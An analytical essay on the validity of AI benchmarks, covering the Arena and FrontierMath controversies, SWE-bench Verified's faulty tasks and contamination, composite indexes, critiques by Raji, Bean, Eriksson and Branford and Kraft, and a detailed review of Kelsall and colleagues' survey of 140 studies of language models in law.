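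Later that month, Singh and colleagues objected more broadly in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that large companies could try many versions on the Arena and publish only the best result. They identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested there before the release. Publishing only the best result inflates the rating through chance alone. If a company submitted 27 equally good versions, and the random error in each rating had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high.

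The operators disputed parts of the study and replied that any developer could test as many versions as it wished. They are right that such testing is useful, since it can show a company which version people prefer. New votes on the chosen version would also gradually remove the 20 points of luck in the example. But this correction happens only if the company releases the version it tested, and Meta had not done so with Maverick.

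### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. It became public only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

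Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that it should have been more open, including with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. It confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set held back for independent checks. The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it that April. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems in its own test.

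Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and a funder can pay for a sound test, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". But the secrecy did do harm, because readers of the December announcement could not know that the company reporting the score had paid for the exam and held most of the answers, two facts they would reasonably have wanted.

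### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source projects and gives the model a description of a fault and the code from before the fix. The model writes a repair without seeing the tests that will grade it. It passes if the fault is gone and everything else still works.

Some of the tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500. It released these in August 2024 as a more reliable measure. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) shows that the company wanted the scores for more than marketing, because it judged the risk from its own models partly by their ability to complete software tasks unaided. Other developers soon adopted the benchmark and regularly reported their scores on it when they launched models.

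OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) withdrew the company's support for the benchmark on 23 February for two reasons, the first of which was faulty tests. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In 49 tasks, the tests required an unstated detail, such as the function name `get_annotation`, and so rejected working fixes. In 26, they checked for features missing from the task description. Seven had other faults.

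The 59.4% is a share of the tasks that OpenAI audited, not of the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, although there may be more among those that OpenAI did not audit. If nobody could solve the flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, which left little room for improvement.

The second reason was contamination. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. Each of the three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task description for some tasks. The questioning model had the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for that in the worst cases. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks each model had memorised, so the size of the effect on scores remains unclear.

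OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Others were switching too, including the Center for AI Safety, which moved its public dashboard to the new benchmark, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI retracted its recommendation. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass, so the faults could raise scores as well as lower them.

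### Many tests, one number

With so many benchmarks in use and some of them discredited, readers increasingly turn to composite indexes, which combine several results into one figure. A prominent one is the Intelligence Index, published by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. When one tester runs the same benchmarks on every model, readers can compare models even if the companies report different benchmarks, and a company cannot leave out its worst result.

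However, an index carries over any faults in its component tests, and the choice of weights adds another. In an invented example, model A scores 80 on coding, 60 on science and 40 on law, while model B scores 60, 60 and 70. With equal weights, B leads by 63 to 60. If coding counts double, A leads by 65 to 62.5. A law firm would do better to look at the law scores alone, where B is 30 points ahead.

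Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful benchmarks for the most advanced models. Combining benchmarks into an index does not solve this problem, because someone still has to write good tests for it.

### Defensible choices and structural injustice

Branford and Kraft argue that the trouble with benchmarks comes from ordinary choices more than from a few dishonest acts. A doctoral student uses the popular test because reviewers expect it, a company reports it because its competitors do, and a buyer consults it because it is available. Each choice is defensible, but together they make it hard for anyone to use a different standard. Following the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, Branford and Kraft call the result a structural injustice, meaning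 a harm that can arise from ordinary, accepted behaviour even when no one does anything wrong.

They find four of Young's five "faces of oppression" in benchmarking. They call it exploitative because many researchers work to improve scores while rich companies are best placed to turn the gains into products. It marginalises people who lack the computing power to compete, or who work on languages missing from the famous tests. Users and researchers are powerless when they must accept tests they had no part in setting. The fourth is cultural imperialism, in which one group's outlook passes for the norm. A study of 20 question-answering datasets, which Kraft co-wrote, found that several contained disproportionately many questions about men and Western places.

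Branford and Kraft also borrow a distinction from the philosopher Maeve McKeown. An injustice is avoidable if powerful agents could change the structure but don't, and deliberate if they maintain it for their own gain. Branford and Kraft class benchmarking as avoidable, so they hold the large AI companies responsible for reform without accusing them of designing the system to do harm.

The evidence supports the first part of this argument, that incentives sustain the practice. Hardy and colleagues' interviews show the pressure to publish, and companies are gaining influence over the tests. Baack and colleagues found that 64.5% of authors on the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers highlighted worked in industry and 27.9% in universities.

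Other evidence fits less well. Most of the benchmarks in company announcements appeared in only one developer's releases, although Branford and Kraft describe researchers as competing on "a narrow set of public scores". The two main scandals they cite are also poor examples of defensible choices, because advertising the rating of a model that people could not download and hiding who paid for a test are ordinary failures of honesty. A disclosure rule would address both without reforming the wider system.

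Branford and Kraft also use the word "injustice" without comparing benchmarking in any detail with the grants to well-known researchers that it replaced. Benchmarking may exclude people today and still exclude fewer than those grants did. To show that the present harms are avoidable, they would need a workable alternative that treats the people excluded today better. They propose local, repeated evaluation for particular uses, with public deliberation, but don't estimate what it would cost or who would pay.

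Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion from a more modest premise, which a reader can accept without deciding whether anyone has suffered an injustice. They argue that when one selection rule dominates, ideas that do badly under it cannot survive, even if they would later prove useful for another purpose. They would keep benchmarks but add other forms of evaluation and reserve some venues for work that cannot compete on scores.

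### The reply from self-correction

Defenders of benchmarking can point to SWE-bench Verified as proof that the system corrects itself. OpenAI found faults in a test it had created, published them and stopped reporting the scores. It later did much the same with the successor it had recommended, and it reported that AI models now make such faults easier to find. Defenders can also point to ImageNet, an older benchmark. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt credits it with reliably supporting better models for nearly a decade, despite intense competition.

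The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests a more self-interested motive, since a contaminated test can make a company's rivals look better than they are. That is speculation, and OpenAI found contamination in its own models too. The faults are real whatever the motive for publishing them.

The correction was slow and incomplete, however. Buyers had 18 months to rely on SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI disowned it, and the replacement it recommended lasted five months. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so others cannot simply remove the bad ones and recalculate the scores. Companies also kept reporting results they knew were doubtful. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 included a SWE-Bench Pro score with a note about evidence of memorisation, and Anthropic added a similar footnote to its results for Claude Opus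 4.7. These episodes partly support Branford and Kraft. They show that a powerful company can weaken a standard when it chooses to, but even OpenAI could not end the use of a popular test by itself.

OpenAI now favours tests that experts write in private and trained reviewers mark, which reduces the risk of contamination but costs more. Private tests also prevent outsiders from checking the results. The GPT-5.5 announcement reported 73.1% on a benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for the previous model, but gave no results for competitors and did not describe what the test contained. Ganhotra proposes that no company should publish a score, public or internal, without an audit trail showing who reviewed the tasks, what they removed and how they checked for leaks.

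## The argument against general benchmarks, and what reviews have counted

More care and honesty could prevent faulty questions and undisclosed deals, but Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that benchmarks of general ability have a problem that neither can fix. They compare ImageNet and GLUE to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. The Muppet Grover walks through a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a room of things found on a wall, then reaches a last door, marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

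### The argument in steps

Their paper is an essay and not a formal proof, but its reasoning comes down to six steps:

1. A benchmark is a finite set of items that particular people collected at a particular time and place.
2. Such a set could represent a general ability only if its makers chose the items systematically, guided by a theory of what the ability consists of.
3. The makers of the best-known general benchmarks did not work that way. The GLUE team gathered 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and dropped many of them for practical reasons, such as licensing and awkward formats. The ImageNet team took its categories from WordNet, an English word database with a different purpose, and ended up with anything from single dog breeds to "New Zealand beach".
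4. The items also reflect where they come from. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Searches in Hindi would have produced very different pictures of a wedding, or even of spice.
5. A larger collection has the same limits, just as more rooms would not complete the museum.
6. A score therefore supports a claim about tasks like those in the set, but not about vision, language or reasoning in general.

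The argument depends more on its second step than its first. A poll of 1,000 people can describe millions of voters because pollsters know who the voters are and can draw names at random. But nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding language, so there is no way to draw a random sample from it.

That is a good reason to distrust the word "general" in a benchmark's name, but an unsystematic test can still be informative. Doctors learn something about a person's health from a resting pulse, even though it is not a sample of that person's health. If scores on a few arbitrary tasks reliably predicted performance on many others, they would be evidence of something fairly general. Raji and colleagues did not test whether they do, so they go too far when they write that such benchmarks "cannot possibly capture anything representative" of the general claims people make for them.

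They would keep benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and use other methods, such as audits and error analysis, for broader questions. In practical terms, they worry about how people use a general score. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had passed the human score on SuperGLUE and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". SuperGLUE consists of eight English-language tasks, half of them question answering.

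### From a concept to a number

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) offer a way to find where a claim goes beyond what its test supports. They adapt a four-level framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001 for measuring abstract, disputed concepts. The table applies the four levels to an invented test of legal reasoning.

| Level | What belongs to it | Legal reasoning |
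|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the term | Arguing from precedent, reading statutes, applying rules to facts, predicting what a court will do |
| Systematised concept | One explicit definition, with observable signs | Applying a given rule of contract law to given facts; the signs are a correct outcome and a mention of each condition in the rule |
| Measurement instruments | Items, instructions and scoring rules | 200 short cases by lawyers, an answer key and a checklist of conditions |
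| Measurements | The resulting numbers | 84% of outcomes correct, 71% of conditions mentioned |

Separating the levels also helps distinguish disputes about the definition from disputes about the instrument. A trial lawyer who objects that legal reasoning includes deciding which facts matter is disagreeing with the definition, and needs no technical knowledge to do so. Someone who notices that the checklist omits a condition has found a fault in the instrument, which its makers can correct without changing the definition.

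According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers often skip the second level and go straight from a broad term to a dataset. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, came with only broad definitions, so the online workers who helped make them had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation counts as a stereotype. They may have decided differently, so it is unclear what the scores measure.

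LegalBench, a large collection of legal tasks, does better in this respect because it divides legal reasoning into six types, which *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes. In one type, the model has to recall a rule, such as the rule on hearsay in US federal courts. In another, it receives the rule and works out the outcome. The invented 84% measures only the second skill, so a model could get this score and still rely on a repealed statute when a client asks an open question.

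Even a perfect score would not show which ability a model has. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) points out that success on a legal test might come from general legal reasoning, from skill at answering questions about a supplied text, or from recognising patterns in familiar kinds of question. All three explanations fit the scored answers equally well. They would lead to different results only on a different kind of task, such as writing a memo that cites current law. Adding more questions of the same kind may not help to distinguish between them, so a bigger benchmark is not necessarily a more general one.

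### What 445 papers said about their own tests

Raji and colleagues drew their evidence mainly from two famous benchmarks, while Bean and colleagues looked for similar weaknesses across a whole field. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning (2018 to 2024) and language processing (2020 to 2024). Of these, 2,189 had "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then kept the 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

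Two reviewers separately read 46 of the papers, and the last column of the table shows how well they agreed.

| What the reviewers recorded | Result | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The paper defines what it measures | 78.2% | 54% |
| The definition is contested (among papers that give one) | 47.8% | 49% |
| The paper gives evidence or reasons for its validity | 53.4% | 54% |
| The items come at least partly from convenience sampling | 27.0% | 38% |
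| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | not reported |

Convenience sampling means using whatever data is easy to get. The 27.0% figure is ambiguous. Bean and colleagues first write that 12.3% of the benchmarks relied exclusively on convenience sampling and "another" 27.0% relied on it partly, which would make 39.3% in all, but they later give 27.0% as the total.

The agreement figures are a bigger problem. If two people never read the papers and each answered "yes, it has a definition" at random 78% of the time, they would agree on 0.78² + 0.22², or about 66%, of the papers. The expert reviewers agreed on 54%. With so few papers the difference may be due to chance, but the reviewers did no better than random guessing. The 38% for sampling is the average overlap between the methods that the two reviewers ticked. Agreement was better on many other questions and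 averaged 68%. Most of the headline percentages are therefore rough estimates, since a single reviewer judged most of the papers. The 16% is probably more reliable, because error bars are easier to spot than a sound definition.

People disagree about what "reasoning" or "harmlessness" means, so a contested definition is also not a fault in itself. A benchmark's makers can choose one meaning and state it, as both Wallach's group and Bean's recommend. Bean, Hafner and colleagues write in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an article for a general audience, that about half of the papers gave no clear definition. That fits the 78.2% only if they count many of the contested definitions as unclear.

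Benchmark papers seem rarely to claim more than their own definitions support. The reviewers judged that a paper's claims stayed within its stated definition in 435 cases and went beyond it in 18, and they agreed on this question 93% of the time. The definitions may still be too broad, and companies may claim more when they advertise a score.

Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their review misses benchmarks that companies released without peer review and benchmarks published in specialised venues, which would include journals and conferences on law and computing.

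### A survey of the critics

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Maria Eriksson and six colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed published criticism of benchmarks rather than the benchmarks themselves. They started with well-cited critiques, then searched the works these cited and the works that cited them. They found about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that deal mainly with the faults of benchmarks, more than half of them from the last two years of that period.

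Eriksson and colleagues sort the complaints into nine classes. Three concern the test itself: badly collected or documented data, weak construct validity, and a narrow focus on text, English and one-off testing. Four concern the people who make and use it, who may neglect the social setting, follow commercial interests, game the scores or adopt a test because others cite it. The last two stem from the pace and complexity of AI. Models outgrow their tests, and test writers cannot write questions about unforeseen dangers.

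One AI system appeared to be good at detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays, but it had learned to recognise the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. Another study compared the available clinical datasets with what medical practitioners said they needed from AI, and found no benchmarks for the tasks they wanted most urgently.

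Such cases show that a fault can occur, but not how often. A search that starts from critiques will mostly find more critiques, so a paper reporting that a benchmark worked well was unlikely to be included. Eriksson and colleagues also excluded by default any papers that propose new benchmarks, although those are the most likely to contain a defence of a test's validity. They did this partly to keep the review manageable and partly because most such papers don't question the assumptions behind benchmarking.

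A review like this can also pass on mistakes. Eriksson and colleagues write that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. In the study they cite, by Koch, Denton and colleagues, that figure is how often researchers used borrowed datasets, not the share of datasets that were borrowed.

The two reviews don't independently confirm the 2021 argument either. Raji co-authored the review by Bean and colleagues, and the review by Eriksson's group treats the 2021 essay as a central reference. But the Eriksson review concludes only that benchmarks cannot be the only or main source of the safety assurances that policymakers want. Because an assurance is of little use if nobody can tell when it fails, a few well-documented failures are enough to support that conclusion.

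### What a missing justification proves

Branford and Kraft draw a much stronger conclusion from Bean and colleagues' counts. They write that the "systematic lack of (evidence for) construct validity" makes many benchmarks "largely useless". The brackets blur the difference between a lack of validity and a lack of evidence for it. The review counted papers that offered no evidence of validity, but a test can be valid even if its makers never defend it, and a long justification may be wrong. A test of adding two-digit numbers, for example, hardly needs a defence.

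The figure for statistics needs the same care. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) observe in *EvalSafetyGap*, their survey of 373 studies, that missing uncertainty estimates do not mean that every reported difference is noise. Readers can often supply a rough estimate. If a model scores 80% on 1,000 independent questions, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so a rival at 60% is clearly worse, but one at 79% may not be. A missing definition is harder for readers to supply, because only the people who wrote the test know what they meant.

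Still, someone has to bear the burden of proof. A court considering a product based on a benchmark that no one has defended has no good reason to rely on that benchmark, even though the court doesn't know that it is bad.

Analysing the scores gives better evidence than reviewing the papers, because it can reveal problems that a count of missing justifications cannot. Desai and colleagues' comparison of 56 benchmarks suggested that BBQ accuracy reflects reasoning more than bias. It also found that model rankings sometimes agreed more closely between benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same answer format, than between benchmarks of the same concept. A score on a multiple-choice test, then, may partly reflect skill with that format.

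### How far better design can go

Many of these faults look fixable, and Bean and colleagues are optimistic. They recommend that benchmark makers define the concept they want to measure, measure only that, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the test's validity. One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy because students take it without calculators. A good score therefore does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. A benchmark maker can fix this by changing the numbers. If a test requires answers in a strict computer format, its makers can test formatting separately and allow retries.

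Outsiders can also check an existing test. Ulurmak and Kurban describe how Scale AI wrote new problems that matched the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Some leading models did about equally well on both sets, but some versions of Phi and Mistral did noticeably worse on the new one, which suggests that they had seen the old problems or similar ones. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing every model's answer to every question, so that anyone can look for bad questions. The paper's archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models.

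These repairs address much of the criticism, but making the first one means accepting Raji and colleagues' main point. To define "legal reasoning" well enough to test it, benchmark makers have to leave out most of its meanings, and the better they define it, the narrower the claim the score supports. Bean and colleagues, for example, consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school maths but ask for more clarity where people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. A repaired test also may not be valid in a new setting. Wallach and colleagues hold that evaluators have to re-examine validity whenever they use a test in a new context, so a sound test of American contract law would need to be re-examined before an Indian court relied on it.

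The remaining disagreement is about whether many narrow tests can together support a broad claim. Bean and colleagues think that a variety of precisely defined benchmarks strengthens the evidence for such a claim. On Raji and colleagues' view, adding benchmarks makes the collection larger but still does not support a general claim. Reynolds gives a separate reason for caution. One study may show that a model answers questions about supplied legal texts well, and another that lawyers produce good memos with a product built on that model. Both studies can be sound, and both are about "legal work", but the first result does not explain or predict the second unless someone has shown that the two are connected.

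Few benchmark makers compare their scores with results from settings closer to real use. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of the papers they reviewed did so, but their detailed records show that this figure consists mostly of 119 benchmarks that the reviewers already considered realistic. Only 23 papers made the comparison.

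## The review of 140 studies of language models in law

Kelsall and colleagues, a team of ten from four British universities, surveyed the kind of specialised legal research that Bean and colleagues left out, and published their results in the journal *AI & Society* in November 2025. They concluded that legal research on language models "largely follows a benchmarking-focussed evaluation framework". They drew this criticism from earlier work, including papers by Orr and Kang and by Liao and Xiao, and the Joint Research Centre's survey of complaints about benchmarks. They also counted what legal researchers had measured and described how the choice of metric might distort the choice of task.

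### How the team chose the papers

The study is a rapid review, a faster and less thorough version of a systematic review. The team searched Scopus, a large database of peer-reviewed research, for work from March 2023 onward, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The first search, in May 2024, returned 101 records, and the team kept 83 after reading titles and abstracts. Kelsall screened them all, and three colleagues checked a sample of 20. A second search in February 2025 returned 150 records. After the team removed duplicates and papers outside its scope, 140 remained.

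According to the description of the team's public dataset, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Legal Use Cases* (2025), the review included papers in English that evaluated a system using a language model for legal work. Theoretical papers also counted if they discussed what success would mean. The description also gives the project's aim, which was to help people who are developing new benchmarks and metrics.

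Kelsall and colleagues acknowledge that searching a single database may have missed relevant work and that searching only in English may overrepresent English-speaking countries. Scopus also has poor coverage of companies' private tests and of reports by courts and advice charities, which are the most likely sources of trials of language models in working offices. The article lists four search phrases but the dataset's description lists only three, so anyone repeating the search would have to guess which list is correct.

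For each paper, the team recorded the area of law, the use case, the task, the models, the metrics, the results and the intended users. The papers covered 46 areas of law. Contract law was the most common, at 10%, and about 11% of the papers dealt with no particular area. The article gives no totals for the intended users, although its argument is largely about them.

### What the papers measured

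Of the 140 papers, 80.7% used quantitative metrics, 35.7% used qualitative evaluation and 21% used both, so about 60% used only quantitative metrics and about 15% used only qualitative evaluation. F1 was the most common metric, used in about 41% of the papers, followed by recall (32.1%), accuracy (30.7%) and precision (30%). ROUGE appeared in 8.5% and BLEU in 6.4%. The papers used 64 metrics in total, but most appeared in a single paper and only seven appeared in five or more.

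These figures show that general metrics were popular, but they are less direct evidence of benchmarking. Under Raji and colleagues' definition, a benchmark needs a dataset that a research community shares, so a researcher who computes F1 on 50 contracts from one law firm is using a general metric without competing on a benchmark. Kelsall and colleagues mention several shared datasets, such as CUAD (a collection of contracts) and the tests from the legal competition COLIEE, but they don't report how many papers used them. The 64 metrics are slight evidence against the diagnosis, because readers can't compare results from two papers that each used their own metric. The 80.7% also includes some metrics made for law, such as the Legal Text Score, although the popularity of F1 and accuracy suggests that few papers used the legal ones.

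The qualitative evaluations were often not fully independent. The authors, typically legal academics, judged the outputs themselves in 58% of them. Legal professionals did so in 34% and law students in 16%, with some papers using more than one group. The article gives the base for these percentages as 28 papers, or 35.7% of the 140, but 35.7% of 140 is 50. The 28 is almost certainly the mistake, because 29, 17 and 8 out of 50 give the three percentages exactly, while no whole number of papers out of 28 gives any of them.

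If the base is 50, legal professionals judged the outputs in 17 of the 140 papers, or about 12%. This figure, which the article does not calculate, supports the complaint better than the popularity of F1 does, because F1 can be the right metric for some legal work, such as finding defective filings in a registry. It is harder to defend research on legal tools in which practising lawyers so rarely looked at the results.

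The table below combines the task counts that Kelsall and colleagues give for each kind of legal work. It leaves out rarer tasks and the retrieval or extraction of information. A paper could set several tasks, so it may be counted more than once in the same row. The article gives some paper totals only as percentages, and the first column is calculated from these.

| Legal work | Papers | Choosing labels | Writing text | Summarising | Reasoning |
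|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing documents | 29 | 12 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Analysing judgements | 13 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Checking compliance | 14 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Answering legal questions | 43 | 9 | 26 | 4 | 9 |
| Predicting judgements | 24 | 23 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Drafting documents | 16 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| All six | | 60 | 48 | 16 | 29 |

Classification, in which a model chooses from a set of labels, was the most common single task. In 23 of the 24 papers on predicting judgements, models had to pick an outcome such as guilty or not guilty. Writing and summarising together accounted for 64 entries, slightly more than classification, and more than half of the papers on answering legal questions required long written answers.

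Several of the published percentages are wrong. The article reports long answers in 58.1% of the question-answering papers, but 23 of 43 papers is 53.5%. It reports classification in 53.2% of the compliance papers, but 9 of 14 is 64%. For document analysis, it reports classification in 19.35% of papers because it divides the 12 classification papers by all 62 papers on legal analysis. The share is about 41% of the roughly 29 papers that analysed documents. The counts for F1 differ by one paper between the text and a table. The totals for quantitative, qualitative and theoretical papers add up to about 145 rather than 140, possibly because a few theoretical papers also contained an evaluation.

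The general picture still holds. Two of the three corrected task percentages show that classification is more common than the article says, so the arithmetic errors mostly weakened the team's own case. But the errors suggest that readers should treat the percentages as approximate.

### From publication pressure to labels

Kelsall and colleagues argue from these counts that researchers are under pressure to publish quickly, so they favour metrics such as F1 and accuracy, which are familiar and easy to compute. These metrics compare a model's output with a definite right answer, so they work best when the model picks a label. This gives researchers a reason to turn legal activities into labelling tasks. Contract review becomes sorting clauses into types, and compliance checking becomes answering yes or no. But labels can't capture much of what lawyers do, so a high score is weak evidence that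 a system would be useful in a law office or a court.

The account of incentives is plausible, but the review team did not ask legal researchers why they had chosen their metrics. The researchers whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed described the same pressure, although those interviews were not about law. The review also cites work suggesting that software developers favour tests of functional correctness because they are most comfortable with them.

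F1, precision, recall and accuracy suit labelling, but the article also lists BLEU and ROUGE. It correctly describes these two as metrics for generated text in one place, but elsewhere calls them "best suited to classification". That is wrong, because they compare wording, and a one-word label has hardly any to compare. A researcher who preferred ROUGE would have a reason to set writing tasks. The error matters little, because the metrics that do suit labelling were several times more common.

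The team also objects to those metrics because a language model tends to reply in sentences, which a program has to turn into labels before it can compute F1. If the model writes that a clause "would probably fall foul of the regulation", a program searching for the word "violation" may mark a correct answer as wrong. Hamdani and colleagues found that the choice of matching rule could change the score greatly. This error comes from the marking program, and researchers can reduce it without changing the task.

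The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the metrics led researchers to the tasks. Kelsall and colleagues write only that the bias towards classification is "arguably a consequence" of benchmarking, and they infer this from the fit between the metrics and the tasks. But researchers who had already chosen classification would also have good reason to use F1. The article doesn't report how often particular metrics and tasks occurred together. Readers could work this out from its dataset, which has separate sheets for metrics and tasks, but even a perfect match would not show which researchers chose first.

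In the table, classification ranges from nearly all the papers on predicting judgements to none of those on drafting. It should be common in every kind of legal work if convenient metrics were the main influence. Another explanation may be the available data. Courts publish their decisions, so anyone who wants to predict judgements can get facts with the outcome attached, but no comparable archive gives the correct answer to a tenant's question about an eviction notice. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Law* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Chinese dataset from 2018 established judgement prediction on a large scale, with more than 2.6 million criminal cases and labels taken automatically from the court documents.

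The choice of model may also affect which task researchers set. LegalBERT, which the review discusses, belongs to a family of models that mainly interpret and label existing text, while the models behind ChatGPT write new text. *Artificial intelligence & justice*, an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation (Sargeant, 2026), explains the difference. A team working with LegalBERT would probably have set a classification task regardless of which metric it preferred.

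These explanations do not fully refute the original argument. A famous dataset comes with a task, labels and usually a metric, and Koch and colleagues showed how readily researchers borrow such datasets. Benchmarks may well have steered legal research towards classification in this way. If so, the remedy is to build new datasets, and a better metric for the old ones would achieve little.

### What a label leaves out

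Kelsall and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that classification misrepresents legal work. One is that it forces a definite verdict on ambiguous cases. Most of the compliance studies required a yes-or-no answer on whether a document obeyed a rule. A lawyer given the same document might say that the point is arguable, or ask for more facts.

This is a good objection to yes-or-no tests, but it does not apply to all classification. Berger and colleagues, who tested models on financial audits, simply added the labels "unclear" and "not applicable". A model can also attach a probability to its answer, which distinguishes close cases from easy ones. The objection is weaker for verdicts than for advice, since a criminal court has to decide between guilty and not guilty however doubtful the case is. Still, only a minority of the studies in the review allowed an "unclear" answer, so the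 criticism holds for most of them.

A more serious problem with labels is that they leave out the reasons. Judges give reasons for their decisions, and lawyers have to justify their advice to clients and colleagues. Only six of the 24 papers on predicting judgements set a reasoning task. In one study the review describes, Luo and colleagues collected 11 definitions of hate speech from Canadian law and the policies of social media companies, then asked models whether online posts met any of them. GPT-4 did well, but when the researchers added an instruction to explain each "yes", performance fell and the models invented more material. The study shows that a model can get a good classification score and still give bad reasons. It is weak evidence about current models, because GPT-4 is long out of date and Luo and colleagues thought their simple prompt might be partly to blame.

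Whether a missing explanation matters depends on the user. A company deciding whether to settle a lawsuit may mainly want an accurate probability of losing. A judge using the same system to help draft a decision needs reasons that the losing side can challenge on appeal. If a paper reports 85% accuracy without specifying a user, readers can't tell which of these needs the system was tested for. This is the review's best support for evaluation in context.

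The review notes that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, can produce a plausible justification for a false answer. The written steps may also differ from the process that produced the answer. The review treats both as threats to legal use, but they are different problems. A lawyer can check a written argument against the statute and the facts without knowing how the model produced it, much as an appeal court reviews a judge's published reasons rather than the judge's private thoughts. Someone investigating whether a system disadvantages a racial group can't rely on the written reasons, because the model may never mention the factor that influenced its answer.

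Some studies asked models to use a recognised legal structure. In the IRAC method, which trainee lawyers learn, the writer states the issue, gives the rule, applies it to the facts and draws a conclusion. Kelsall and colleagues consider this better than a general instruction to think step by step, but they warn that legal reasoning doesn't always reduce to such a procedure.

Their last reason is tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for expertise that people cannot fully put into words. Legal members of the project's advisory board told the team that clients often want to know how severe a particular judge is, or what tactics the other side's lawyer favours. The team argues that language models cannot access such knowledge because it is not always written down.

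That goes too far as a general claim. Many courts keep records of past sentences, and a lawyer can type a description of an opponent's habits into the system. Some knowledge will still be left out, such as a sense that a client is holding something back. The evidence for this part of the argument is also thin, since it comes from remarks at an advisory meeting and not from the 140 papers. If some expertise cannot be put into words, better metrics will not capture it either, so the team concludes that people must continue to work alongside the systems.

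### Prototypes and practice

Research on narrow tasks can still be well done. Kelsall and colleagues acknowledge that most of the studies concern prototypes and other early-stage work. They take the idea of research realism from Liao and Xiao, by whose standard it is fine to report a prototype's F1 score unless the paper goes on to recommend the prototype to law firms. The review does not count how many papers made such a recommendation.

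The review also gives no counts for two of its main conclusions, that many studies did not involve legal professionals in the design and that research favours static laboratory settings over real ones. Both are probably true, and the estimate that professionals judged outputs in about 12% of the papers is consistent with them. But without knowing how many studies consulted lawyers at the start or how many took place in a working office, nobody can use the review to measure whether research improves on either point.

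A review of methods also cannot show that the scores are poor predictors of how the systems perform in practice, because that requires comparing the scores with what happens when lawyers or clients use the systems. The team is better read as claiming that the published studies rarely give a law firm evidence that a score would carry over to its own work.

### What the team recommends

Some of the recommendations follow directly from the counts. Kelsall and colleagues want researchers to consult lawyers and clients before choosing a task, and they suggest surveys, workshops and trials in a closed test environment at a law firm. At one of the team's workshops with leading UK firms, a speaker compared how well language models do different kinds of legal work with how many hours lawyers spend on each. That comparison could help researchers find time-consuming work that the models do well, which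 a table of accuracy scores would not identify.

The review also recommends testing related tasks together. A system that advises a tenant has to find the right law, apply it and explain the result in plain language, and good scores on three separate tests do not guarantee that it can do all three tasks in sequence. The review further recommends combining numerical metrics with human assessment and developing metrics for particular kinds of law and particular countries.

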